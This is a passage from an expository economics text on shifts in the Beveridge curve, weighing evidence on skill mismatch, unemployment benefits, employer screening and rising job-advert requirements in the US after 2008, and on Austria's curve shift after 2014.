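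Nickell and colleagues also studied unemployment itself, which rose by 6.8 percentage points in Europe between the 1960s and 1990–95. They attributed about 55 per cent of the rise to changes in benefits, taxes, unions and employment law. These changes explained a significant part of the rise in some countries, including Britain, but almost none of it in Germany. The estimate depends heavily on how long unemployment persists. In their equation, 86 per cent of one year's unemployment carries over to the next, so a lasting change in benefits eventually has about seven times its first-year effect. They also did not allow for governments changing benefits or employment law because unemployment was high.

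*Unemployment in the OECD since the 1960s. Do we really know?* retested a 2005 follow-up by three of the four economists, which had found that unemployment and labour market institutions moved together over the long run. This result disappeared once the test allowed for the small number of countries and the links between them, and the paper concluded that the estimated effect of institutions was probably spurious. The Beveridge curve equation uses the same kind of slowly changing data, so its estimates for benefits and home ownership are open to similar doubt.

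## The Great Recession in the United States and the skill mismatch question

When the American Beveridge curve next moved outward, economists could track it with a national vacancy survey. Unemployment rose from an average of 4.6 per cent in 2006 to 10.0 per cent in October 2009. Şahin and colleagues note that construction and manufacturing accounted for 54 per cent of the 7.4 million jobs that employers cut during the recession. Employers then began to advertise jobs again, but unemployment fell slowly and was still 8.2 per cent in the middle of 2012.

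Ghayad (2013), in *A Decomposition of Shifts of the Beveridge Curve*, fitted a Beveridge curve to data from January 2001 to August 2009 and measured how far later months lay outside it. In September 2009 unemployment was 1.1 percentage points higher than the curve implied. The gap was 3.0 points in April 2010 and still 2.1 points in January 2013.

A loop explains only a small part of this. Unemployment fell very slowly between October 2009 and mid-2012, by about 0.06 percentage points a month. In the economy of 100 workers, when unemployment is 9.5 and falling at that pace, there are enough vacancies to bring it down to 9.0 eventually. The loop therefore adds about half a point to unemployment.

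### Kocherlakota's speech

Narayana Kocherlakota became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in October 2009, which gave him a place in the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, where American interest rates are set. On 17 August 2010 he gave a speech in Marquette, Michigan, published by the Minneapolis Fed as *Inside the FOMC*. He pointed out that the vacancy rate had risen by about 20 per cent between July 2009 and June 2010 while unemployment had gone up slightly. He blamed mismatch, saying that firms had jobs but could not find suitable workers, and he thought that geography, skills and demography were probably all involved.

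The Federal Reserve had kept its short-term interest rate close to zero for more than 18 months, and it owned $2.3 trillion of assets, over two and a half times as much as in September 2008. If people were out of work because spending was too low, the Fed had reason to do more. Kocherlakota said that monetary stimulus had made factories want to hire, but that the Fed "does not have a means to transform construction workers into manufacturing workers". Killingsworth had objected to the 1964 tax cut on similar grounds.

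Kocherlakota estimated that unemployment would have been about 6.5 per cent, not 9.5, if the old relation with vacancies had held, and concluded that most of the existing unemployment was mismatch. He had fitted Shimer's model, in which workers and jobs land at random in many small labour markets, to the years before the recession:

| | Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Unemployment in the model |
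|---|---|---|---|
| Average, December 2000 to December 2007 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| June 2008 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| June 2010 | 2.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% |

The model fits the data well until the recession deepens, but it cannot test whether mismatch caused the gap that then opens between the model and the data. It leaves out benefits, search effort and recruiting effort, so all unemployment in it is mismatch, and its Beveridge curve shifts only if the number of workers per market changes. Kocherlakota's fitted value was 210.5 workers per market. To produce 9.5 per cent unemployment with a vacancy rate of 2.2 per cent, this number has to fall to about 130, which would mean that the typical American labour market shrank by almost 40 per cent in two years. A change in technology or trade seems unlikely to have done this.

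The size of the gap also depends on which months count as part of the old curve. Kocherlakota dated the breakdown from June 2008 and got a gap of about 3 points for June 2010. Ghayad, who treated the months up to August 2009 as part of the old curve, got 1.5 points for the same month. Other estimates that Şahin and colleagues cite are between 2 and 3 points.

### Mismatch by industry, occupation and county

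Şahin and colleagues measured mismatch directly. They took vacancies by industry from JOLTS, which distinguishes 17 industries. They took vacancies by occupation and by county from Help Wanted OnLine, a database that the Conference Board started in 2005 by collecting adverts from about 16,000 online job boards and removing duplicates. They used official statistics for the unemployed and assumed that each person was looking for work in the industry or occupation of their last job.

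The difference between actual unemployment and what it would have been under their planner is mismatch unemployment:

| Division of the labour market | Mismatch unemployment, 2006 (points) | October 2009 (points) | Share of the 5.4-point rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 industries | 0.26 | 1.01 | 14% |
| 4 broad types of work | 0.41 | 1.07 | 12% |
| 21 occupational groups | 0.85 | 2.00 | 21% |
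| Narrower occupational groups | 1.33 | 2.91 | 29% |
| 280 counties and metropolitan areas | 0.32 | 0.46 | 3% |

Their conclusion that mismatch explains at most a third of the rise comes from the highest of these figures. When they allowed for differences between occupations in productivity and matching efficiency, the 29 per cent fell to 17 and the 21 per cent to 11.

Mismatch explains even less of the fall in matching efficiency. The studies they cite estimate that fall at between 15 and 30 per cent, while mismatch across industries and occupations reduced monthly hires by an additional 4 per cent. Most of the deterioration in hiring must therefore have had another cause or occurred within the categories they used.

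### Why narrower occupations give a higher figure

The estimate rises with narrower occupations because surpluses and shortages of workers within a broad group cancel out. Suppose builders and health workers each have four unemployed people and four vacancies. The hires-lost index is zero. Splitting the health workers into nurses, with one unemployed person and three vacancies, and care assistants, with three unemployed people and one vacancy, raises the index to 0.07. The split would have left the index unchanged if nurses and care assistants had the same ratio of vacancies to unemployed people.

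Using more categories does not by itself raise the mismatch index. Şahin and colleagues had more than ten times as many local areas as occupational groups, yet the index across areas was only about a tenth as high, and it stayed flat through the recession. Many economists had expected it to rise because house prices had collapsed and homeowners who did not want to sell at a loss might turn down jobs elsewhere, an idea known as house lock. Lazear and Spletzer report further evidence against house lock from the economist Henry Farber, who found that moves fell mainly among renters.

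The estimate for occupations kept rising as they were divided more finely, up to the limit of the data. The household survey found only about 4,600 unemployed people in an average month, so Şahin and colleagues left out about 60 per cent of the 93 narrower groups as too small to measure. Those groups contained about 16 per cent of the unemployed, so a larger survey might have given a figure above a third.

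A recession, however, magnifies existing mismatch, which raises the estimate. If employers cut vacancies by 60 per cent in both occupations, from 1 to 0.4 for machinists and from 4 to 1.6 for nurses, unemployment settles at 14.4, compared with 11.0 in an economy where any worker can fill either kind of vacancy. Mismatch unemployment rises from 2.1 to 3.4 points, although no demand has moved between the occupations.

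By the highest estimate, mismatch accounted for 1.33 of the 4.6 points of US unemployment in 2006 and 2.91 of the 10.0 points in October 2009. Total and mismatch unemployment both roughly doubled, so the share due to mismatch stayed at 29 per cent. Şahin and colleagues attribute 29 per cent of the rise in unemployment to worsening mismatch, but part of that is probably the effect of a general shortage of jobs on an economy that already had mismatch.

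They also allowed for firms responding to mismatch by posting fewer vacancies, and too many of those in shrinking occupations. The result depends on how steeply recruiting costs rise as firms open more vacancies. With a steepness close to published estimates, the contribution of mismatch across the 21 occupational groups rises from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. If costs rise only half as steeply, it reaches 1.5 points, or 28 per cent of the rise in unemployment. They had few published estimates to rely on, so this is one of the less certain parts of their argument.

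The assumption about where people search had only a small effect on the estimates. Using records of the jobs that unemployed people actually moved into lowered the contribution of industrial mismatch from 0.75 to 0.65 percentage points and hardly changed that of occupational mismatch. Adding people who had given up looking for work, or employed people looking for another job, also made little difference.

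### Graduates

Occupational mismatch explained a larger share of the rise in unemployment among better-educated workers:

| Education | Rise in unemployment (points) | Part due to mismatch (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 8.5 | 0.98 | 12% |
| High school diploma | 6.9 | 0.89 | 13% |
| Some college | 5.3 | 0.97 | 18% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 2.7 | 0.65 | 24% |

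Mismatch accounts for a high share of the rise in unemployment among graduates, which does not fit the common picture of unskilled workers shut out of skilled jobs. Şahin and colleagues suggest that education makes people more adaptable but also more specialised, and a lawyer's training is of little use in a hospital. In percentage points, however, mismatch added less to unemployment among graduates than among other groups, and its share is high only because other causes added so little.

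Online adverts did not reliably state the schooling required, so Şahin and colleagues made the strong assumption that each occupation's vacancies were divided among education groups in the same proportions as its existing workers. If employers were asking new recruits for more education than existing staff had, there would be fewer vacancies for less-educated workers than the calculation assumes. The table also leaves out mismatch between education groups, because it measures mismatch only between occupations within each group.

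### Mismatch rose and fell with the recession

Lazear and Spletzer studied whether the increase in mismatch lasted. They calculated the movers index, the share of the unemployed who would have to switch industry or occupation to equalise tightness, for 12 industries and 9 occupational groups. Across industries, the index rose from 0.14 in January 2007 to 0.32 in April 2009. By late 2011 it had returned to its pre-recession level, although unemployment was still above 8 per cent. Across occupations, the index started higher, rose less and fell slightly below its earlier level.

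Manufacturing, construction, government, and education and health accounted for most of both the rise and the fall. Education and health had slightly more vacancies than unemployed people in 2006, but about twice as many unemployed people as vacancies in 2011. Training machinists as nurses would not have found them work straight away, because even this industry had too few jobs.

The categories are very broad, and the recovery in an index can hide considerable disruption. Between October 2009 and March 2012 the number of unemployed construction workers fell by 787,000, but construction jobs also fell by 480,000, so many of these workers must have found work in other industries or stopped looking. In manufacturing, by contrast, unemployment fell by 864,000 and employment rose by 874,000. Lazear and Spletzer regard movement out of an overgrown industry as a normal part of a business cycle,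 but it is still reallocation for a builder who has to start again in another industry.

Şahin and colleagues, using narrower occupations and a different index, also found that mismatch began rising before the recession, peaked around its end in mid-2009 and declined through 2010. The outward movement that Ghayad measured began only in September 2009 and continued for years, so the curve was moving out while mismatch was falling. We would expect some delay, because people put out of work by mismatch take time to find jobs even after it eases. But mismatch was mostly gone by the end of 2011, so it cannot easily explain a gap of 2 points in January 2013.

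Industrial mismatch accounted for 23 per cent of the rise in unemployment around the 2001 recession, compared with 11 to 14 per cent of the larger rise around the Great Recession. The 2001 recession did not shift the Beveridge curve.

### The long-term unemployed

Ghayad and Dickens found the shift in all six industries they examined, in every age and education group, and among both blue-collar and white-collar workers. It took less than a year, and most of it happened in the last six months of 2009. The shift of the 1970s was about twice as large and took eight years.

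Separating the unemployed by how long they had been out of work gave a quite different result. The relation between unemployment and vacancies had not changed for people unemployed for less than 27 weeks, and the whole shift was among those unemployed for longer. This second group made up more than 40 per cent of the unemployed from December 2009, compared with a previous record of 26 per cent in 1983.

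Ghayad and Dickens concluded that something other than skill mismatch was probably responsible, since workers with the wrong skills should have trouble from the start of their unemployment. But mismatch alone can produce a shift that barely shows among the short-term unemployed, which weakens this part of their argument. In the example in which employers want one machinist and four nurses, a machinist's chance of finding a job is 16 per cent a month, so about a third of unemployed machinists have been out of work for at least six months. Moving from the balanced economy to this one raises short-term unemployment from 4.7 to 5.2 and long-term unemployment from 0.3 to 1.9.

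The evidence by industry is harder to reconcile with mismatch. Ghayad and Dickens plotted each industry's vacancies against unemployment among people who had last worked in it. Every industry had more unemployment than before at a given level of vacancies. If demand had moved from factories to hospitals, each industry would have moved along its own curve and only the curve for the whole economy would have shifted, as with the machinists and nurses. Mismatch within industries could explain the rise in every industry if employers in all of them began to need skills that their former workers lacked, but that change would have had to spread through the whole economy in about six months.

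### Benefits, employers and the mix of job seekers

Unemployed Americans can normally draw benefits for up to 26 weeks. During the recession Congress extended this in stages to as many as 99 weeks in the states with the highest unemployment. People may search less or turn down poor jobs while they have benefits, and the extension affected those unemployed for more than 26 weeks, the group in which the Beveridge curve had shifted.

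Ghayad tested this explanation by separating people who had lost their jobs, most of whom could claim, from those who had quit, were looking for a first job or were returning to the labour force, most of whom could not:

| Month | Gap, all unemployed (points) | Job losers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| April 2010 | 2.96 | 2.13 | 0.84 |
| September 2011 | 2.94 | 1.89 | 1.07 |
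| January 2013 | 2.08 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The two columns do not quite add up to the total because he fitted a separate curve for each group. By January 2013, people who mostly could not claim benefits accounted for nearly half of the gap, so he concluded that benefits explained at most half of it. The shift among job losers was also concentrated in people over 44, although younger job losers could draw the same benefits.

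The limit of one half depends on how cleanly the groups are divided, and some people who had returned to the labour force could still claim. Extended benefits may also raise measured unemployment without keeping anyone from a job. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a summary by Nick Bunker, describes research by Kory Kroft and colleagues in which the extension kept many people in the labour force who would otherwise have stopped looking. Such benefits move the curve outward, but ending them would mainly reduce the number of people who count as unemployed.

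The evidence on wages supports the same conclusion. Lazear and Spletzer report that the economist Casey Mulligan attributed most of the fall in working hours to benefits and other support that made work less worthwhile. Another economist, Jesse Rothstein, replied that employers would then have had to raise wages. Wages had fallen, so although weak demand could have hidden an effect of benefits, that effect must have been smaller than the effect of weak demand.

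Employers may also have avoided people who had been out of work for a long time. Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo tested this by sending thousands of fictitious CVs to employers in 100 American cities. Employers called back fewer applicants as the time out of work shown on the CV increased, and most of the drop came in the first eight months of unemployment. Because the applicants were fictitious, differences in their skills or effort cannot explain the drop.

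Screening by employers could reduce hiring substantially. If employers ignored all the long-term unemployed, who made up 42 per cent of the unemployed in June 2012, the square-root matching formula implies that hires would be 24 per cent lower than if they considered everyone. If employers treated two long-term applicants as equal to one other applicant, hires would be 11 per cent lower. The first figure is within the range of estimates for the fall in matching efficiency, and the second is a little below it. The recession added less than these figures, because some long-term unemployment existed before 2008. Screening also explains why the Beveridge curve shifted after unemployment had been high for some time. But it cannot have started the rise in long-term unemployment, because it only affects people who have already been out of work for months.

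Employers also recruited less actively, according to research by Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger that Lazear and Spletzer cite. Recruiting intensity, which includes advertising, pay offers and hiring standards, fell in the recession and stayed low from 2009 to 2011. When applicants are plentiful, a firm can leave an advert up and wait for someone ideal. Lazear and Spletzer also cite a study that found employers made 38 per cent fewer hires per vacancy after the recession than the earlier data predicted.

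Another possibility is that the mix of job seekers had changed. At the unemployment peak of the early 1980s, 21 per cent of the unemployed were on temporary layoff and 42 per cent had lost their jobs for good. In October 2009 the figures were 8 and 55 per cent. People on temporary layoff usually return to their old jobs without the employer advertising them. When there are fewer such people, the same numbers of unemployed people and vacancies will lead to fewer hires, even if no individual's chance of finding work has changed.

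Robert Hall and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl later found that matching efficiency appears to fall by 28 per cent between 2007 and 2009 if all unemployed people are treated as alike. In their estimates, nearly all of this fall disappears after accounting for the changing mix of job seekers, including those who already have jobs, which leaves a slow decline from 2001 to 2013. Lazear and Spletzer found, however, that differences in why people had become unemployed explained little of the increase in the length of unemployment since the early 1980s, because unemployment had lengthened within almost every group.

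### The curve by 2019

Kocherlakota changed his mind within two years. In September 2012 he proposed keeping interest rates extremely low until unemployment reached 5.5 per cent, provided that inflation stayed within a quarter of a point of the 2 per cent target. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, Kocherlakota (2016) explains that inflation had weakened and that research, which he says Lazear had summarised well, had shown his concerns about mismatch to be "largely misplaced". He does not think his mistake had much effect, because the rest of the committee had forecast inflation better. But he faults the committee for aiming for a slow recovery even though it expected inflation to stay below target.

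Inflation stayed below 2 per cent from early 2012 while unemployment fell to about 5 per cent. Congress let emergency unemployment benefits lapse at the end of 2013, and unemployment fell by about a point over the following year, though demand was also recovering. By September 2019 unemployment was 3.5 per cent, the lowest since 1969, and inflation was still low. Kocherlakota had said in 2010 that monetary policy could not reduce most of the unemployment at the time. Most of that unemployment was not structural, since the rate fell this far without pushing up inflation.

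The curve also moved most of the way back. In 2019 the vacancy rate averaged about 4.5 per cent and the unemployment rate 3.7 per cent. Kocherlakota's version of Shimer's model implies unemployment of about 3.3 per cent at that vacancy rate, so the gap between actual and implied unemployment had shrunk from about 3 points to less than half a point. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who had jobs was again about 80 per cent, as in 2007, so the recovery was not simply the result of discouraged workers no longer being counted as unemployed.

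This outcome is less conclusive about mismatch in 2010, because a serious mismatch that slowly eased would also have ended in low unemployment. Nine years are long enough for many workers to change occupation, for others to retire and for young people to choose different careers. At the pace of net mobility that Shimer cites, between 9 and 27 per cent of workers could have moved over that period. The better evidence against serious mismatch in 2010 is that the mismatch indices fell early and the shift appeared in every industry at once.

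Low unemployment also does not mean that people moved without loss. If a builder took a worse-paid warehouse job in 2012, the Beveridge curve reflects that he found work but not that his wage fell.

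## Rising skill requirements in American job adverts, 2007–2019

The mismatch indices for the Great Recession compared unemployed people with vacancies within each occupation. If a firm hired office administrators without degrees in 2007 but advertised the same post only to graduates in 2010, the indices would still count an unemployed administrator without a degree as a match for that vacancy, although the firm would not interview her.

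During the slow recovery, many employers said they could not find qualified people. Some jobs may have stayed open because the work had changed and applicants lacked the skills for it. Others may have stayed open because employers asked for more than the work needed, or offered less than qualified people could earn elsewhere. The reason matters for policy because a stronger economy makes employers less choosy and more willing to raise pay, but does much less for people who lack a skill.

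### Detroit and Pittsburgh

Burning Glass Technologies, now called Lightcast, collects adverts from about 40,000 job boards and company websites, removes duplicates and records what each employer asks for. Its data cover 2007 and every year from 2010. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used nearly 100 million of these adverts. Employers stated an education requirement in 34 per cent of them in 2007 and in 57 per cent in 2010–15. The share with a bachelor's degree as the minimum rose from 17 to 27 per cent.

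Some of this rise probably occurred only because adverts got longer. Employers listed at least one specific skill in 73 per cent of adverts in 2007 and in 91 per cent later. Hershbein and Kahn therefore compared metropolitan areas instead of relying on the national rise. For each of 381 areas, they predicted the recession's damage from the area's mix of industries in 2004–05 and how those industries fared nationally. They did not use actual job losses, because changes in the local workforce or in what local employers wanted could also have caused them. They then compared areas with high predicted damage, such as Detroit, with areas with low predicted damage, such as Pittsburgh.

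By 2010 the share of adverts with an education requirement had risen 5.4 percentage points more in hard-hit areas than in lightly hit ones. Unemployment in the two groups converged within a few years, but in 2015 the gap in education requirements was still 4.1 points, 76 per cent of its original size. Experience requirements rose by an extra 5.0 points, and 85 per cent of that remained in 2015. The extra rise was about 2 points each for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as analysis and problem solving. The rises occurred within occupations, so they did not come from a change in the mix of jobs advertised.

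Hershbein and Kahn link the rise to technology that replaces routine tasks, which are those that follow fixed rules, such as processing invoices or checking parts on an assembly line. When software processes the invoices, the remaining clerk spends more time on cases that need judgement. In their account, the recession led firms to make changes they had been putting off. A firm with few orders loses little by reorganising, and some of the least productive firms close and are replaced by more productive ones. If that is right, the places and firms that raised their requirements should also have bought more equipment, and routine office jobs should have changed most.

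Hershbein and Kahn found that between 2006 and 2012, workplaces in hard-hit areas added about 1.5 more personal computers per pre-recession employee than workplaces in lightly hit areas, though a few extreme cases inflate this figure. In hard-hit areas, the firms that invested most raised their requirements by 30 to 50 per cent more than the firms that invested least. Requirements also rose further in clerical, administrative and sales jobs than in others, and by 2015 pay in those jobs had grown about 0.5 per cent more. Employers cut routine factory jobs heavily but did not lastingly raise the requirements for the rest.

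The evidence for this explanation is good but circumstantial, and it has two weak points. Firms that invested little also raised their requirements. The extra rise in requirements for computer skills, which are closest to the proposed cause, did not last especially well. Within occupations, it fell from 2.0 points in 2010 to 1.3 in 2015, when it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

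### When job seekers are plentiful

Firms may also raise their standards in a recession because more qualified people apply. An employer might accept someone without a degree but get a little more out of a graduate. If an average of 0.5 suitable graduates apply each month, the chance that at least one applies that month is 39 per cent, and requiring a degree could leave the job unfilled for months. If a recession raises the average to 1.5, the chance is 78 per cent, and she may as well put the degree in the advert. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) builds its model on this choice. The model implies that she will drop the requirement when graduates become scarce again.

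Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, studied 36 million of the Burning Glass adverts from 2007, 2010 and 2012. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the share of adverts requiring a bachelor's degree rose by about 0.6 points within detailed occupations, and the share requiring at least four years' experience rose by about 0.8. Even for the same job title at the same firm in the same state, both shares rose by about 0.5 points.

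Unemployment figures alone can't easily show whether employers raise their requirements because they have more applicants, since a recession also changes technology and demand. The three economists therefore studied soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, who were looking for work for reasons other than a recession. The withdrawal added between 200,000 and 300,000 veterans a year to the American labour force. Many returned to the states where they were born, and many took jobs in fields such as policing, security or aircraft maintenance. Employers raised their requirements more in the states and occupations where more veterans would be expected, based on their birthplaces and usual work. Veterans' birthplaces did not affect firms' production methods, so the number of applicants must itself affect what employers ask for. However, veterans enter a limited range of jobs, and the effect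 may be larger or smaller in others.

In the 2016 paper, which covers the recovery from 2010 to 2014, a one-point fall in a county's unemployment rate went with a fall of about 0.27 points in the share of adverts requiring a degree. Fracking provided the reverse of the veterans test, because gas drilling drew workers away from farms, timber firms and factories in the same counties. Those employers did not use the new drilling methods and mostly sold to customers elsewhere, yet they lowered their requirements when workers became scarce.

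### How much of the rise lasted

Hershbein and Kahn rejected the idea that the rise was mostly opportunism. They argued that the evidence of a reversal relied on 2012, when requirements dipped briefly. In an earlier version of their paper, they added that the *Downskilling* estimates left out about 35 per cent of the adverts, weighted by importance, and gave small counties the same weight as large ones. These are serious objections to any claim that requirements returned to normal, but they do not affect the result for the veterans. Hershbein and Kahn themselves found that the extra education and experience requirements for routine factory jobs faded within a few years.

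A later team, Modestino, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *No Longer Qualified?*, followed 94 occupations to 2019 with about 200 million adverts. Its estimate can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Estimate | Temporary share |
|---|---|
| Modestino, Shoag and Ballance: rise in degree requirements, 2007–10, explained by more job seekers | 18% |
| The same for experience requirements | 25% |
| Hershbein and Kahn: extra rise in education requirements in hard-hit areas, gone by 2015 | 24% |
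| The same for experience requirements | 15% |
| Modestino, Burke and colleagues: rise in degree requirements within occupations, gone by 2019 | 10% |

The rows measure different things, and Modestino, Burke and colleagues cite earlier work that put the temporary share of the rise at a third. Still, by every estimate, at least two-thirds of the rise persisted. The two camps differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Employers being choosier in a slack market cannot explain why the higher requirements remained in the tight market of 2019.

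The lasting rise in requirements was concentrated in a few occupations. In 61 of the 94 occupations, the share of adverts requiring a degree rose by less than the average of about 11 percentage points between 2007 and 2010. In 18, it rose by more but then fell back noticeably. Employers raised their requirements sharply and kept them up in only 15, including lawyers, financial specialists and marketing managers. They also kept adding software skills in these 15 during the recovery, which supports Hershbein and Kahn. For marketing managers, the share of adverts mentioning customer-tracking software rose by nearly 8 percentage points.

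To see whether this affected hiring, Modestino, Burke and colleagues split each of the 15 occupations into a market for graduates and a market for everyone else, then recalculated the hires-lost index. Between 2010 and 2013 the ordinary index fell from 0.121 to 0.065, while the new one fell only from 0.203 to 0.179 and did not fall further in the following years. They conclude that the ordinary index does not capture a barrier to hiring within occupations.

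The barrier created by degree requirements is probably smaller than the new index implies. Splitting any occupation tends to raise the index, as the paper acknowledges, and this split assumes that an unemployed graduate can fill only a vacancy that requires a degree. The index also stayed high while the Beveridge curve moved most of the way back by 2019, so this kind of mismatch cannot have been the main reason the curve had stayed shifted outward.

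The job-finding figures are more persuasive evidence of harm to individuals. In the 15 occupations, people without a degree found work more slowly than graduates throughout the recovery. In other occupations, they were finding work faster than graduates by 2016.

### What factories could not find

Online adverts show what employers ask for but not whether they find it. In 2012 and 2013, Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 900 manufacturing establishments, in what Weaver (2013) describes as a nationally representative survey. In their report for the Economic Policy Institute, 76.3 per cent of factories had no vacancy open for three months or more, and nearly 65 per cent had no vacancies at all. Only 16.1 per cent said a lack of skilled workers was a major obstacle to their financial success.

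About 24 per cent of factories had a vacancy of three months or more, which is two-thirds of the factories that were recruiting at all. These figures make hiring look harder than it was, because a factory that fills its jobs in a fortnight will usually have none open on the day of a survey, so surveys over-represent slow vacancies. But about one factory in ten had a long-term vacancy rate above 10 per cent, and those factories had real difficulty hiring.

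Most of the skills required were ordinary. About 38 per cent of factories needed production workers with more than basic maths, at a level taught in a good high school or a community college. In *Skill demands and mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (2017), Weaver and Osterman found that factories needing higher-level maths and reading were more likely to have long-term vacancies, while those needing computer skills or problem solving were not. So the computer requirements that employers were adding to their adverts did not explain why production jobs stayed open. Long-term vacancies were also more common in factories that belonged to industrial clusters or wanted highly specialised skills, but the regional supply of workers did not predict them. Weaver and Osterman suspect poor coordination between employers and the places that train workers.

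Weaver told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a skills gap could account for unfilled jobs in at most 16 to 25 per cent of factories, compared with 60 to 70 per cent or more in other surveys. Part of the difference may be that managers complain of a shortage more readily than they report a job left vacant for three months. But Weaver's survey covers one industry at a time of high unemployment, and it would miss the problem at a factory that had given up on finding a machinist and stopped advertising.

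### The wage test

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2015 that employers' complaints are poor evidence of a shortage. Firms that cannot find enough welders can offer more money, so a widespread shortage should raise welders' wages. American wages grew slowly for most of the recovery, which Jesse Rothstein and Katharine Abraham also took as evidence against mismatch. Cappelli added that many workers have more education than their jobs need, so a degree in an advert may describe the people who already do the job rather than what the work requires.

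One reply is that average wages don't show what happened in the occupations that matter. Modestino, Burke and colleagues found that median pay rose faster in the 15 occupations with lasting requirements than in the others, mainly because of gains near the top. Employers were paying extra for something, and workers who did not have it could lose. The economists Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska found that earnings fell sharply for people who lost a job in an occupation where technology had changed the skills required and had to move to worse-paid work. If some people's pay rises while others' falls, the average may hardly move.

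Wages can also respond slowly to a shortage. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described this in 1959 for engineers and scientists, whose employers kept finding that demand had outpaced the salaries they were offering. But in their account wages rise throughout the shortage, so it explains a delay better than years of flat pay. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland's finding that wages bunch together in recessions better explains how pay could stay flat during a shortage in 2010 than in 2014.

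A firm may also have reasons not to offer a higher wage. Suppose it employs 50 machinists at $25 an hour and could attract one more at $27. If it has to pay everyone the same, the extra machinist costs $27 plus $2 for each of the other 50, or $127 an hour. The firm will leave the vacancy open and may sincerely say that it cannot find a machinist, although it could find one at $27. Flat wages alongside unfilled jobs are consistent with this story, but they are not evidence that workers lack skills.

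The wage test is therefore useful evidence against an economy-wide skill shortage, but much weaker evidence against shortages in particular occupations. Hershbein and Kahn found extra pay growth of 0.5 per cent in routine office jobs, which suggests mild pressure there.

### Employers in no hurry

The matching formula treats all vacancies alike. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger showed in 2013 that employers do not: workplaces that are growing quickly fill each vacancy much sooner than workplaces that are not. The difference comes from recruiting effort, which in the economy of 100 workers can go into the formula next to vacancies:

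hires = 0.38 × √(U × effort × V)

When employers' effort is 1, there are five vacancies and five unemployed people, as before. If every employer makes a fifth less effort, unemployment rises to 6.1 with the same five vacancies, as it did when the unemployed searched a fifth less. To keep unemployment at 5, employers would have to keep 6.25 vacancies open, and the average job would be vacant for 3.3 months instead of 2.6. The vacancy rate would rise from 5 to about 6.2 per cent without any loss of workers' skills or increase in the difficulty of jobs.

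Modestino, Shoag and Ballance regard their results as some of the first direct evidence that recruiting effort falls in a slump, since raising requirements is one way to hold out for a better applicant. A vacancy with a raised requirement looks like a skill shortage to the employer and to anyone counting vacancies. It differs from one because the employer relaxes the requirement when applicants become scarce.

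The rise in requirements was still too small to account for the outward shift of the Beveridge curve after 2009. Between 2007 and 2010, degree requirements spread to about another 10 per cent of all adverts, and requirements for four years' experience to about another 6 per cent. Even if these were entirely separate adverts and none of them led to a hire, effective vacancies would have fallen by 16 per cent and, by the square-root formula, hires by about 8 per cent. Much of the 15 to 30 per cent fall in matching efficiency must have had other causes, such as the changed mix of job seekers, or recruiting effort that does not appear in the text of an advert, like how soon a manager calls an applicant back.

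## Austria after 2011: lost routine work or new workers from abroad

The Great Recession hardly moved Austria's Beveridge curve, which had been stable since 1995. Unemployment rose from about 4 to 5.5 per cent but recovered quickly. The curve shifted later, between 2014 and 2016. *A Beveridge curve decomposition for Austria* (Christl, 2020) reports that unemployment rose from 5 to a record 6.2 per cent in those years, while the vacancy rate almost doubled, from 0.6 per cent to more than 1. On the kind of hyperbola that Dow and Dicks-Mireaux drew for Britain, unemployment would have been about 3 per cent at a vacancy rate of 1 per cent.

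These vacancy rates are low because they count only the jobs that employers report to the public employment service. Employers report fewer than two-thirds of their vacancies, and mostly the less skilled ones (Schiman 2020, *Labor Supply Shocks and the Beveridge Curve*). In 2018, 13 per cent of reported vacancies required at least a high-school diploma, compared with 40 per cent of unreported ones. The Austrian curve therefore mainly describes the market for less skilled work.

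René Böheim and Michael Christl attribute the shift in Austria's Beveridge curve to worsening mismatch, above all in routine manual jobs. Stefan Schiman, of the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), attributes it to a rise in the number of job seekers after Austria opened its labour market to workers from eastern EU states.

### Matching by type of task

Böheim and Christl (2021), in *Mismatch Unemployment in Austria*, used the employment service's registers for 2004 to 2016. They sorted 119 occupations into five types according to their main tasks:

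| Type of task | Share of jobs | Share of unemployed | After 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual, such as running a machine | 13.3% | 31.7% | Unemployment up sharply |
| Non-routine manual, such as repairs or serving guests | 30.5% | 30.7% | Curve almost unchanged |
| Routine cognitive, such as bookkeeping | 19.2% | 14.6% | Vacancies up, unemployment flat |
| Interactive, such as selling or managing | 21.6% | 13.4% | Vacancies up in most states, unemployment up moderately |
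| Analytical, such as research or design | 15.4% | 7.3% | Little change |

The shares are averages for the whole period. Routine manual workers already had poor job prospects before the shift, with an average of about 16 registered job seekers per reported vacancy.

Böheim and Christl estimated a matching function and its average efficiency before 2014 for each type of work and each of the nine federal states. They then calculated what unemployment would have been in later years if efficiency had stayed at that average. Mismatch unemployment is the difference between actual unemployment and this figure. Nationally, it rose from about 0.5 per cent to more than 2 per cent. In routine manual work it rose from about 2 per cent in 2013 to almost 8 per cent in 2016, and in interactive work from about 1 to 3 per cent.

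Routine manual workers are about a seventh of the labour force, so a 6-point rise in their mismatch unemployment rate adds roughly 0.9 points to the national rate, a little over half of the total increase. This supports Böheim and Christl's view that this group contributed most.

It is less clear that the cause was mismatch, meaning that job seekers and vacancies were spread differently. The method counts every loss of matching efficiency, including losses that occur because people search less. The machinists and nurses each stayed on their own curve when demand moved, but the curve for Austrian routine manual work moved outward in every state except Upper Austria. Employers were hiring fewer of these job seekers than before at the same tightness, and a shift in demand toward the other four types does not explain that. Mismatch among the occupations within the group, choosier employers or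 longer spells out of work might explain it.

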